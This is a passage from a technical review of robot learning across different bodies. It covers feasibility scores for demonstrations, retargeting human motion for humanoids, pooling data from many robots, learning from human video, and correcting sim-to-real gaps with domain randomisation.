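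Training samples each transition with probability proportional to $w = w_f w_o$, the product of its demonstration's two scores. A demonstration with scores of 0.75 and 0.61 has a product of 0.46, so each of its transitions is sampled a little less than half as often as one from a demonstration that scores 1 on both.

In the main test, a robot arm had to bring an object down to a table without hitting an obstacle. The arm could take many paths with all seven joints, but only two with four joints locked. The learner was the arm with three working joints. It received 1,000 demonstrations: 10 good and 495 poor ones from its own body, and 495 good ones from the seven-jointed arm. Cao and Sadigh used the same proportions for two simulated animals, a swimmer and the four-legged Ant. The table shows average returns after training.

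| Learner | No scores | Feasibility only | Optimality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-jointed arm, simulated | −1,415 | −1,412 | −1,124 | −979 |
| Three-jointed arm, real | −1,177 | −1,203 | −902 | −500 |
| Swimmer, back joint locked | 20 | 24 | 63 | 122 |
| Swimmer, front joint locked | 12 | 0 | 150 | 167 |
| Ant, legs near the direction of travel | −48 | −42 | 689 | 1,979 |
| Ant, legs pointing sideways | 1,152 | 1,621 | 1,389 | 1,709 |

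Feasibility alone made a clear difference only for the Ant with sideways legs. Its limited effect is unsurprising, since half of the demonstrations were feasible but poor. The last two columns are the fairest test of the feasibility score because both methods use the returns, which plain imitation doesn't. Adding feasibility helped in every row, though only slightly for the swimmer with a locked front joint.

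### Learning feasibility as a separate task

The weak point of this method is the inverse dynamics model. Random motion rarely includes skilled, coordinated movement, so the model may fail to reproduce a demonstration that the body could perform after practice. The demonstration then gets a low score because of the model's error.

Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, replace the model with a second decision problem. It has the learner's own body and dynamics, but the reward at each step is minus the distance to the demonstration's state at that step. Reinforcement learning finds the policy that follows the demonstrations most closely, and the distance that remains determines the score:

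$$w = \exp\left(\frac{-\sum_t \gamma_f^{\,t}\, d_t - C}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$, $\gamma_f$ is a discount factor of 0.9, and $C$ is usually the highest total reward that any demonstration achieves. Each attempt begins at the start of a demonstration. The researchers considered starting from every demonstrated state, but the learner might be unable to reach some of them. In the simulated walking and swimming tasks, learning the score took about 500,000 steps, less than 1% of the 70 million that imitation needed.

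Each learner received a few dozen demonstrations from each of two bodies similar to its own and 500 from each of two very different ones. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Simulated robot | What differed | No score | Inverse-model score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Joint limits | 31 | 48 | 74 |
| Walker2d | Foot friction | 261 | 227 | 3,144 |
| HalfCheetah | Strength of the legs | 2,444 | 2,594 | 2,831 |
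| Hopper | Gravity | 3,010 | 1,916 | 3,330 |

The older score lowered the average return on Walker2d and Hopper, so an inaccurate filter can be worse than none. The learned score had the highest average on all four robots, but its advantage over the older score wasn't statistically significant on Swimmer or HalfCheetah. Another method, designed to follow demonstrated states more strictly, did worst on every robot and averaged −7 on Hopper, which suggests that trying harder to copy an impossible motion does more harm.

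Cao and colleagues also tested an arm that had to put a book into the empty part of a shelf. With seven joints, the arm could go around the books already there, but with three it had to lift the book over them. The three-jointed arm learned from 43 demonstrations by the seven-jointed arm and only 5 by a three-jointed one. In 100 trials, it succeeded more often than every alternative, by margins far too large to be due to chance.

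The score has two limitations. Because of $C$, the most easily followed demonstration always scores 1, even if the learner can't perform any of them. With a discount of 0.9, a distance at step 50 counts only about half a percent as much as the same distance at the start, so an impossible move late in a long demonstration barely affects the score.

### Judging feasibility from experience

A robot can also estimate feasibility while it learns the task. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) train a network to compress pairs of states from the robot's own experience into a few numbers and then reconstruct the pairs. The network reconstructs unfamiliar kinds of transition less accurately than familiar ones. Its error replaces the replay distance in a score with the same form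 as Cao and Sadigh's, and the discriminator gives less weight to demonstrated transitions with low scores.

The first test used a moving point with a speed limit. Between rounds 100 and 3,000 of training, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.92 for feasible demonstrations and from 0.02 to 0.14 for those that were too fast. The learner reached its goal in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for imitation without weights.

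In the harder test, a four-legged robot with a gripper had to walk to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a hand-held device, deliberately including fast reaches and steep tilts. The researchers trained the robot's policy in simulation and then ran it on the real robot. It succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, while a policy trained without weights succeeded in 6 of 40.

This score is based on the assumption that whatever resembles the robot's experience is feasible. Early in training, the score can't separate motions the robot hasn't tried from motions it can't perform. The system therefore relaxes its limits as training goes on, which lets in more demonstrations but may admit some the robot can't perform. Takebayashi and colleagues point out that feasibility can also depend on terrain, obstacles and the placement of objects, which their score leaves out.

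A score can improve the demonstrations themselves if the demonstrator sees it before trying again. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*, showed people how feasible their movements were for the robot so that they could adjust their next attempt. Four people took part in the study, which used the task of inserting a pipette into a vial.

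### Converting human motion for humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have arms and legs arranged like ours, so engineers usually convert a recorded human motion to fit the robot before it learns from it, a step called *retargeting*. A typical program scales the human skeleton to the robot's size and finds joint angles that put the robot's hands, feet and other key points in the corresponding places. A policy then learns in simulation to follow the converted motion, called the reference, while keeping the robot balanced.

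Matching a demonstrator's positions doesn't guarantee that a robot can perform the motion. Suppose a person takes 70 cm steps and the robot's legs can manage only 50 cm. If the program shortens the leg swing but still moves the hips 70 cm per step, the foot that should stay planted has to slide 20 cm. Other conversions put a foot below the floor or one leg through the other. *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos* (2026) adds that reference motions based only on geometry often violate limits on balance and motor torque. *Shooting for Contact* (2026) points out that a policy given an infeasible reference must both find a feasible version of the motion and learn to stabilise it.

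Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, measured how much the choice of conversion affects the learned policy. They used three programs to convert 21 motions for one humanoid, the Unitree G1, and added the manufacturer's own conversions. They then trained a separate policy on each converted motion, with identical settings. On 14 of the motions, the choice made almost no difference, and success rates were close to 100%.

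The exceptions were severe. Policies trained on two long dances converted by a program called PHC never reached the end in the ordinary simulator tests, while policies trained on the other conversions succeeded at least 99% of the time. PHC's converted motions sank into the ground, by 60 cm in one case. A policy trained on a third PHC conversion, of a two-minute dance, succeeded every time, so length wasn't the problem. Another program, ProtoMotions, made the robot's legs pass through each other in a stop-and-go run, and the policy trained on that motion succeeded in only 20% of trials. The researchers' own program, GMR, produced sudden jumps at the waist in one dance, and the resulting policy succeeded 96% of the time in the simulator where it had trained but only 51% in a second simulator with realistic delays and sensor noise.

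The reference motion's starting pose also affected success. In the second simulator, one policy for a turning motion succeeded in 14% of trials when the reference began at its first frame and in every trial when it began 49 frames later. The robot always started from the same default pose, and it couldn't safely reach the first frame's pose from there.

Discarding bad recordings before conversion can help more than collecting new ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHUMA*, started with 231 hours of human motion, much of it reconstructed from internet videos. They removed short clips in which the person moved jerkily, floated above the ground or was badly out of balance. Some of these clips showed people sitting on chairs, which a robot can't copy in a simulator with no chair. On 504 newly recorded videos, a policy trained on all 231 hours succeeded 39.1% of the time, while one trained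 on the 62 hours that passed every filter succeeded 79.6% of the time. Both data sets went through the same conversion program, so the difference came from the choice of recordings.

Preserving contact is harder when the robot handles objects. *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents the body, the object and the ground as one mesh and deforms it as little as possible, while preventing planted feet from sliding and limiting collisions. On box-carrying motions, policies trained on its reference motions succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 71% for PHC and 51% for GMR. GMR's references kept the hands in contact with the box for the largest share of the time, but often by placing them inside the box. On ordinary motions without objects, policies succeeded every time with either OmniRetarget's references or the manufacturer's, even though the manufacturer's contained some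 sliding and penetration.

*ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) converts the motion inside a physics simulator. A policy tries to follow the reference while the system adjusts the reference towards what the robot's body can do. On the G1, policies trained on the converted motions completed 97.5% of motions, compared with 95.5% for OmniRetarget and 89.9% for GMR. On a squat robot 84 cm tall, the figures were 95.1% for ReActor, 79.9% for OmniRetarget and 91.2% for GMR. A conversion program that works well for one body may therefore work less well for another. Foot sliding alone doesn't explain the results, because OmniRetarget's references for the G1 had more sliding than GMR's but led to better policies.

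### When a feasible path is a poor choice

All these methods test whether the learner can reproduce a motion, but the learner may have a better option. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, especially when the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner. Suppose the three-jointed arm demonstrates the shelf task to the seven-jointed one. Every demonstration lifts the book over the others, and the learner can reproduce them all. If going around the other books is quicker, the learner can't discover that from these demonstrations, however they are weighted.

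The ledge from the second section is a more dangerous case. A walker that slips on 3% of its steps does better on average by taking the detour. But each safe step has a probability of 0.97, so a recorded crossing of the ledge still meets the formal definition of feasibility, and most replays would match the recording exactly. Cao and Sadigh's optimality score is also higher for the ledge, because it uses the return in the recording, where nobody fell.

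Cao and colleagues describe an extension for random dynamics that averages the distance over possible outcomes, although they tested only deterministic tasks. The extension would lower the ledge's score by an amount that depends on how far a fallen walker is from the demonstrated path. A fatal fall that ends close to the path could therefore lower the score less than a harmless detour would.

Sometimes the learner has to depart from the demonstration to succeed. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid to run up to a wall and flip backwards off it. A human foot bends at the arch and keeps its grip, but the robot's rigid foot has to lie flatter against the wall. The researchers stopped rewarding the robot for matching the angle of the human foot and doubled the permitted error in hand and foot position from 25 to 50 cm. The real robot then completed the flip in all five attempts. In *ULTRA*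 (2026), a robot that handles objects similarly follows the human body only loosely and is rewarded for making the right contacts.

It isn't always clear how a robot should depart from a demonstration. Müller and colleagues ask whether a robot copying a person climbing stairs should climb imaginary stairs or walk on the flat ground when its own world has no stairs. Their system can apply an artificial force to the robot's body to help with motions it couldn't otherwise perform, but using this force incurs a penalty. When they converted human motion for a four-legged robot, the robot stopped following one motion because that reduced the penalty.

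Demo-JEPA gives the learner more freedom by turning the demonstration into a series of subgoals, which the learner reaches by planning with a model of its own dynamics. The learner can then replace motions that suit only the demonstrator's joints. But the subgoals still come from the demonstrator's route, so a clumsy walker would head for the middle of the ledge even if it planned each step perfectly for its own body.

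## What happens when one model learns from many robots and from people?

The methods in the previous section judge demonstrations for one learner at a time. Engineers can instead pool recordings from many bodies and train a single network on all of them, without first scoring the demonstrations for feasibility. Each robot then serves as an advisor to all the others, including those whose bodies its behaviour doesn't suit. The results range from large gains to complete failure, sometimes within the same experiment.

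### Fitting different bodies into one network

A neural network normally has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, but robots differ in how many joints they have. Engineers often solve this with a shared action format. The network outputs the gripper's target position, angle and opening, and each robot's software converts these into joint movements. RT-X, an early family of such models, learned from Open X-Embodiment, a collection that puts data sets from many robots into a common form.

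The same command can still have different physical effects. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a survey of models meant for many robots, point out that an instruction to move slightly forward may make one robot press harder on an object than another robot would. The effect also depends on how often a robot carries out commands. If each command means "move 1 cm", a robot that carries out 50 commands per second travels at 50 cm per second, while one that carries out 20 per second travels at 20 cm per second. Ai and colleagues, in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, add that gripper commands can't express everything a robot must do in tasks that need the whole body.

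Another approach gives the network a description of the body it is controlling. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, use a network that processes each joint separately and then combines the results. In simplified form, it computes

$$z = \sum_j \alpha(d_j)\, h(o_j)$$

where $o_j$ is the current reading from joint $j$, $d_j$ describes that joint, $h$ turns the reading into a list of numbers, and $\alpha$ sets how much the joint counts. The list $z$ has the same length whether the robot has 12 joints or 30, so the rest of the network can be the same for every robot. A description also helps to separate robots that look alike but respond differently to commands. It rarely covers everything, though. Domae and colleagues note that knowing how an arm's joints connect doesn't determine how its gripper presses on an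 object or how much the object slips.

Engineers can also share most of the network and train a small adapter for each robot, such as a final layer that produces that robot's commands. The adapter can learn details that a description of the robot leaves out, but it needs recordings from the new robot. Domae and colleagues report that adapting OpenVLA took 10 to 150 demonstrations, while adapting RoboCat took 100 to 1,000 examples.

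### Sixteen robots, trained separately and together

Abe and colleagues measured what each robot gains or loses from pooling data across robots. They simulated nine four-legged robots, six two-legged ones and one with six legs. Each robot learned to walk by trial and error, and the researchers used recordings of this training to build three kinds of data set, each with a million steps per robot. The expert set contained only the fully trained robot's behaviour. The replay set sampled evenly from all of training up to expert level. The poor set took 70% of its steps from the early, clumsy phase and 30% from the late phase. Each set had one version for walking forwards and one for walking backwards.

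A new policy then had to learn from the recordings without any practice of its own, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. The main method, implicit Q-learning, estimates values from the recordings and then imitates the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

$$w(s,a) = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an action worth 1 more than the state's estimated value gets a weight of 2.7, and one worth 1 less gets 0.37. When the researchers pooled data from all 16 robots, this weighting did no better than behaviour cloning on expert data but beat it on three of the four mixed data sets. On the poor backward set, cloning scored 41.4 and the weighted method scored 38.7.

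Pooling expert data for walking forwards was harmless. The average return was 63.3 for robots trained separately and 63.4 for those trained together, and no robot's return changed by more than 1.5. The result was very different with the poor forward data.

| Robot | Legs | Expert data, alone | Poor data, alone | Poor data, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1 | 4 | 53.8 | 14.6 | 27.4 |
| Unitree Go1 | 4 | 54.0 | 14.5 | 40.1 |
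| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger | 4 | 53.0 | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| ANYmal C | 4 | 44.5 | 43.6 | 42.7 |
| Barkour v0 | 4 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Barkour vB | 4 | 53.3 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Bittle | 4 | 36.2 | 45.7 | 44.9 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Talos | 2 | 108.4 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| Robotis OP3 | 2 | 89.3 | 102.6 | 98.3 |
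| Nao | 2 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 86.4 |
| Cassie | 2 | 79.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Hexapod | 6 | 74.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 63.3 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

The average fell by less than 2 points, even though the Go2 gained almost 39 and the G1 lost 78. Robots trained alone on poor data either did about as well as they did with expert data or failed badly. Pooling helped four of the seven robots that had failed alone, all of them four-legged. Of the nine that had succeeded alone, seven did about as well with pooling and two did far worse.

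Abe and colleagues suggest that the H1 and G1 did worse because the pool contained little data from similar bodies. That fits the gains among the four-legged robots, which supplied more than half of the data. But the OP3 and Nao also walk on two legs, and their performance fell by only about 5%. By the same explanation, the six-legged robot should have been the most affected, but its performance had almost no room to fall because it had already failed when trained alone.

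The G1 could still benefit from other robots' data. In a separate test, the researchers trained a network on the other 15 robots and then continued training on the G1 alone. This network learned faster than one that started from scratch. Tests with Cassie and Badger gave the same result.

### How one robot's training can undo another's

Training improves a network by making many small changes to its adjustable numbers. Suppose there are only two such numbers. Robot A would improve fastest if they moved in the direction $g_A = (3, 1)$, and robot B if they moved in the direction $g_B = (-1, 1)$. Pooled training moves them along the average, $(1, 1)$. For a small change, each robot's improvement is proportional to the dot product of its own direction with the change. A gains $3 + 1 = 4$, while B gains $-1 + 1 = 0$, compared with the 2 it would have gained from training alone.

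If two more robots need the same change as A, the average becomes $(2, 1)$ and B's result is $-2 + 1 = -1$, so each round of training makes B worse. Nothing is wrong with B's data, but the other robots outweigh it.

Abe and colleagues measured such conflicts by the cosine similarity between two robots' directions:

$$C = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

This measure is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For A and B it is −0.45. The share of robot pairs with a negative value rose as the researchers added poor data, and as they expanded the set from three similar robots to all nine four-legged robots and then to all 16 robots.

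Across all 16 robots, conflict is only weakly linked to harm. The correlation between a robot's average similarity to the others and its gain from pooling is about 0.28, calculated from the published figures. Among the six robots whose return changed by more than 10 points, it was 0.815. ANYmal B had the lowest average similarity, 0.070, and lost almost nothing, while the G1 had a similarity of 0.088 and its return collapsed.

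An attempt to remove the conflict provides better evidence. The researchers described each body as a graph of torso, joints and feet, measured the distance between every two graphs, and grouped robots with similar bodies. Robots with more similar bodies tended to need more similar changes (a correlation of 0.63 across pairs). In each round of training, all the robots update the shared value estimates together, and then the groups update the policy one at a time, in random order. Because the groups still share a single policy, one can partly undo another's progress. But each group computes its update from the policy left by the previous group, which probably lets a small group correct some of the damage.

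On the poor forward data, grouping raised the average return from 37.6 to 52.0, well above the 39.4 from training each robot separately. Part of this gain came from updating the policy more often, once per group. Ordinary pooled training with the same number of updates reached 44.2. Random groups also added updates but reached only 38.7, so extra updates can't explain the whole gain. An intuitive split by number of legs, with a separate group for two-legged robots that have no torso, lowered the average to 34.5. With expert data, grouping made almost no difference.

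### Folding shirts on a robot with no laundry data

All 16 robots had data for the task they were learning. A harder test is whether a robot can do something that only other robots have demonstrated. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and instructions into robot commands. The researchers trained it on data from many kinds of robot, videos of people and general material from the web. Most of its recordings of laundry folding came from a small, light two-armed robot. They tested it on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. They had collected no laundry data for these arms.

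Starting with a T-shirt lying flat on the table, the model folded it in 80% of trials. This version had help from a separate image generator, which produced pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators folded shirts by controlling the same arms remotely. They averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e, and they had no warm-up. Their success rate over three attempts each was 80.6%. On a finer score that gives credit for each fold, the operators did somewhat better, with 90.9% against the model's 85.6%.

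These figures don't rule out a real difference between the model and the operators. Thirty attempts can't produce a rate of exactly 80.6%, so either the count or the rate is slightly off. If the operators succeeded 24 times in 30, their long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 91%. They would also probably improve with practice, and their results depend partly on how awkward the UR5e is to control remotely. The comparison therefore shows that the model can transfer a delicate skill to another robot about as well as an expert can on a first try, but not that it folds as well as someone who knows the robot. Physical Intelligence built the model, chose the operators and ran the comparison.

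The way the model folded is at least as informative as its success rate. On the small robot, the operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the position of those arms better. In another task, people demonstrated putting shirts in a bag by holding it open with one arm and filling it with the other. The model did the same task with a single UR5e arm. Replaying the demonstrated movements could not have produced either result.

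Neither case involved a robot that was completely new to the model. The model had trained on recordings of the UR5e arms doing other tasks, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, and may have learned from them how those arms grip best. In *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, Ai and colleagues recommend distinguishing transfer to a robot with no data at all from a new pairing of a known task and a known robot, as in shirt folding. The π0.7 researchers also acknowledge that, with so much varied data, they can't rule out that related skills appear under another label.

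Poor recordings did a lot of damage in the 16-robot study, but they were useful here because the model was also given information about their quality. During training, each recording could be labeled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether it contained mistakes. When the robot is working, the researchers prompt the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. This lets the model learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them.

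Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models on laundry data, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, each with and without the labels. As they added worse recordings, performance kept rising with labels but could fall without them. This shows that adding poor data needn't make a model worse. It doesn't show that labels would have helped the G1, because the experiment was about the quality of demonstrations and not differences between bodies.

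### Learning from videos of people

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated people as one more kind of robot. The team, from Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology, used π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model.

People did household tasks while wearing a camera on the head and, in most of the experiments, one on each wrist. Software reconstructed the position of each hand in three dimensions. The researchers used points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define the hand's position and angle in the same form as a robot gripper's. They didn't estimate how far the hand was open, so the model had to use robot data alone to learn when to close the gripper.

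In each test, the human videos showed something missing from the robot data. The researchers trained π0.5 further on an equal mix of these videos and robot recordings of the most similar task, then compared the resulting model with a version trained further on only the robot recordings.

| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
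| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

These gains came from only 14 hours of human video, but they depended on what the model had learned before. The researchers repeated the tests with models that had seen 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data, and with one that had also trained on data from other types of robot. Human video didn't help at 0% or 25%. On the dresser task, it didn't help at any level up to 50%, and may have made the robot worse. It clearly helped at 75% and above, and helped most when the model had also learned from other types of robot.

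More robot experience couldn't replace human video on the egg task. Without the video, sorting accuracy levelled off no matter how varied the earlier training was, because no robot had demonstrated sorting. Varied training mainly made the model better at using the video.

The results were weakest for clearing a table. Recordings from the robot used in the test helped much more than human video on that task, whereas the two were about equally useful on the egg and dresser tasks. For table clearing, human video and 400 demonstrations from a second robot of a different type each improved on the starting point, but neither matched data from the test robot.

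Kareer and colleagues also tested which part of the model benefited from human video. On the two tidying tasks, one part chooses the next step in words and another turns the words into movement. When only the first part learned from the video, the second carried out some instructions incorrectly. Told to pick up a spice bottle, the robot might reach for one that was already on the tray. When only the second part learned from the video, the first kept repeating the instruction long after the robot had picked up the bottle. Training both parts on the video worked better than training either one alone.

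To explain this, the researchers propose that varied training leads a model to represent people and robots in the same way. They found that the model's internal responses to the two kinds of recording overlapped more as variety increased. The explanation fits the results, but later evidence suggests that such overlap isn't always necessary.

### More human video

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video. They filtered about 18,000 hours of video down to about 1,850 and trained models on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or all of what remained. Some models, like π0.5, were built on a network that had learned from images and text. Others were built on a video generator and learned to predict both the robot's actions and the video that would follow.

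All the models predicted robot hand movements in recordings kept out of training. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, training on all of the human video instead of 1% of it reduced the error in wrist position by about 20% for the first kind of model and 19% for the second. On simulated recordings, the reductions were 15% and 10%. Predictions of wrist angle and fingertip position did not consistently improve.

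Yuan and colleagues suspect that hand tracking is too inaccurate to capture small movements. They also point out that a human hand and a robot hand may need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. Human video therefore seems much better for teaching a robot where to put its hand than what to do with its fingers.

Using a hundred times as much human video modestly increased the number of completed tasks. After further training on a simulated robot, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one kind of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other, which is 13 and 14 more successes, respectively, in 240 trials each. Neither increase would be statistically significant by itself, although both models improved.

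Kareer and colleagues saw much larger gains from far less video, but their recordings showed the same kitchen, objects or sorting rule that the robot would face, while Yuan and colleagues used general footage. A few hours of video that fill a known gap may therefore help more than a large general collection.

*EgoStudy* also gives reason to doubt that a model must represent people and robots alike. With more human video, the first kind of model's internal responses to people and robots became more similar. This didn't happen consistently in the models built on a video generator, yet they still got better at predicting where the wrist should go. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that has to predict video needs to retain information about what kind of hand is in the picture.

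### Which recordings help a new robot

When a laboratory buys a new arm, it can usually collect only a few demonstrations on it and has to decide what other data to collect. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) compared the options while keeping the number of demonstrations the same. They trained π0.5 on recordings from other robots and 50 demonstrations from the new robot, none of which showed the exact task or scene used in the test.

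They considered three ways the new set-up might differ: the camera angle, the appearance of the robot and its surroundings, and the shape of the arm and gripper. For each, they varied how diverse the other robots' recordings were and how closely those recordings corresponded to each other. Unpaired recordings had no particular correspondence. Task-paired recordings showed different robots doing the same task with the same objects in the same places. Trajectory-paired recordings also followed a similar path. To find these, they used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two recordings in time so that matching moments line up, then measures how far apart the paths still are.

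Diverse recordings were enough to handle differences in what the camera sees. More camera angles and more varied scenes raised success by an average of 17 percentage points. For a new arm or gripper, adding more kinds of hardware barely helped, raising success only from 42% to 44%. Pairing the recordings helped more with new hardware, raising success by an average of 23 points over unpaired recordings.

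This makes sense because a model trained on images of a cup from a hundred angles can probably recognise it from another, while recordings of one robot picking up cups and another opening drawers don't show how either would do the other's task. The model can learn which movements correspond from recordings of both robots picking up the same cup. The researchers didn't change the network or label the pairs for it.

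They also combined paired recordings with the large, mostly unpaired Open X-Embodiment collection. In each batch of recordings from other sources, 60% came from the collection and 40% from the paired set. This mixture raised success by an average of 19 points in simulation and by more than 20 on real robots, compared with the collection alone. The paired recordings also came from the researchers' own robots and scenes, which may account for some of the gain. The experiments with equal numbers of paired and unpaired recordings are therefore better evidence that pairing itself helps.

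In another test, the robots had to learn two tasks from BRIDGE, an existing public data set. With BRIDGE alone, no robot succeeded at either task in any scene. With paired recordings added, the best success rates in a toy kitchen were 75% for putting a strawberry in a pot and 65% for stacking blocks. In a less similar scene, on a wooden table, they were 50% and 40%. Old recordings that seem useless for a new robot may become useful once a small paired set shows how the two robots' movements correspond. But Yang and colleagues worked in only two buildings and don't know how much paired data a more general transfer would need.

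### What success rates hide

Two models can have the same published success rate on a new arm even if one needed much more data and human help. Suppose both succeed 80% of the time, but one needed ten demonstrations and an hour of calibration, while the other needed 400 demonstrations, several weeks of adjustments and a person who stopped the arm whenever it was about to hit something.

Domae and colleagues looked for this information in papers on nine groups of well-known systems. For seven groups, they found no counts of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries in the main papers or public supplements. For three of the nine, the papers didn't describe the set-up or calibration in enough detail. Without such information, a reader can't tell how much of a robot's success is due to the model and how much to the people around it.

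The survey proposes a standard list of things to report, including the data collected on the new robot, changes to the model, calibration, resets, interventions and causes of failure. It also recommends plotting performance against the amount of work done on the new robot, which would show whether a method works after five demonstrations or only after several hundred.

The survey also sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the main work that remains before they can run on a new robot. The four categories were connecting plans to the robot's skills, matching the model's output to the robot's controls, handling contact and force, and safety and recovery. It placed none of the 21 under safety and recovery.

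The categories run from early stages of the work to late ones, and each group was placed according to its main remaining problem. A method would reach the last category only if its controls and its handling of contact no longer posed a bigger problem. That category is empty, which suggests that no group has got that far, not that safety is solved. Domae and colleagues conclude that safe stopping and recovery haven't yet become a central research goal for these models. The sorting required a good deal of judgement. The three researchers who did it independently all agreed on only 10 of the 21 groups, although most disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

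*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of robots that learn, recommends judging a system by its robustness, efficiency, safety and autonomy. These criteria can conflict. A robot looks more autonomous when people intervene less, but without help it needs, it may damage something or never finish the task.

Even a detailed count of failures may not show what to fix. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that closes its gripper without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may be wrong for that gripper, or the command may have arrived too late. More demonstrations from other robots might help with the choice of grasp, but they wouldn't correct a slow controller. The robot also has to detect that its gripper is empty before it can try again.

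## How can experience from an inaccurate simulator be filtered or corrected?

A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking, so engineers often train a policy in a simulator first. The simulator acts as an advisor that supplies experience. If it leaves out the friction in a knee joint, that friction is missing from every simulated step. It may also ignore the delay between a command and the movement, make the motors too strong, or miscalculate the force between the feet and the ground. Training can make these errors more harmful, because a policy that maximises reward will exploit any error that raises it.

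### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation changes the simulator slightly in each training episode by drawing new values for friction, mass, delay and other settings. The policy is trained to do well on average across these versions. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) interprets the spread of values as representing the engineers' uncertainty, and adds that the variety keeps the policy from overfitting to one simulator.

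Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, study the ideal result of this training. With $M$ simulators, it is the policy

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} V_i^{\pi}$$

where $V_i^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in simulator $i$. They assume that one of the simulators matches reality exactly, although nobody knows which. The policy can remember what has happened so far in the episode, so it may be able to work out which world it is in and adapt.

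The policy that does best on average across simulators can still be wrong in the real world. Suppose that nine simulators of the ledge have a slip chance of 0.1% per step and one has 3%. The ledge's average penalty is then 6.8, compared with 15 for the detour, so the policy takes the ledge. If the real slip chance is 3%, this is the wrong choice, even though training included the correct simulator. Very wide randomisation can cause the opposite mistake. If half the simulators have a slip chance of 0.1% and the other half 10%, the ledge's average penalty is about 25, and even a walker that rarely slips will take the detour. In *ASAP*, a paper on a method for training agile humanoid robots, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also warn that randomisation can produce overly cautious policies.

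Memory would help if the walker could test its grip on flat ground, but on the ledge it may get no clear evidence of a high slip chance until it falls. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. For a fixed, finite set of simulators, the loss over $H$ steps then grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$. In their example, the agent makes one permanent choice among $M$ options, and a different option is right in each simulator. With ten options, the agent chooses wrongly 90% of the time.

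A policy may also fail to experiment when its mistakes are reversible. Chen and colleagues describe a choice between two actions. The first has an average reward of 0.5 in every simulator, while the second averages 1 in one simulator and less than 0.25 in the rest. With 100 steps and 405 simulators, trying the second action once loses at least 101 points in total across the 404 simulators where it is worse, and can gain at most 50 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average reward across simulators therefore never tries it. If the real environment matches the one simulator where the second action is better, this policy earns 50 points out of a possible 100. The $\sqrt{H}$ result doesn't rule this out, because that bound also grows with the number of simulators.

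Settings such as friction vary continuously, so a randomly drawn simulator almost never matches reality exactly. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that with many settings, the chance of drawing even a close match is exponentially small. For example, if "close" covers a fifth of the range of each of ten settings, about one simulator in ten million is close in all of them. Engineers therefore need good prior knowledge to choose the ranges. In *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), policies trained with uniform randomisation performed unpredictably on real robots. Changing the ranges also doesn't help when every simulator leaves out the same real force.

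### Correcting the reward

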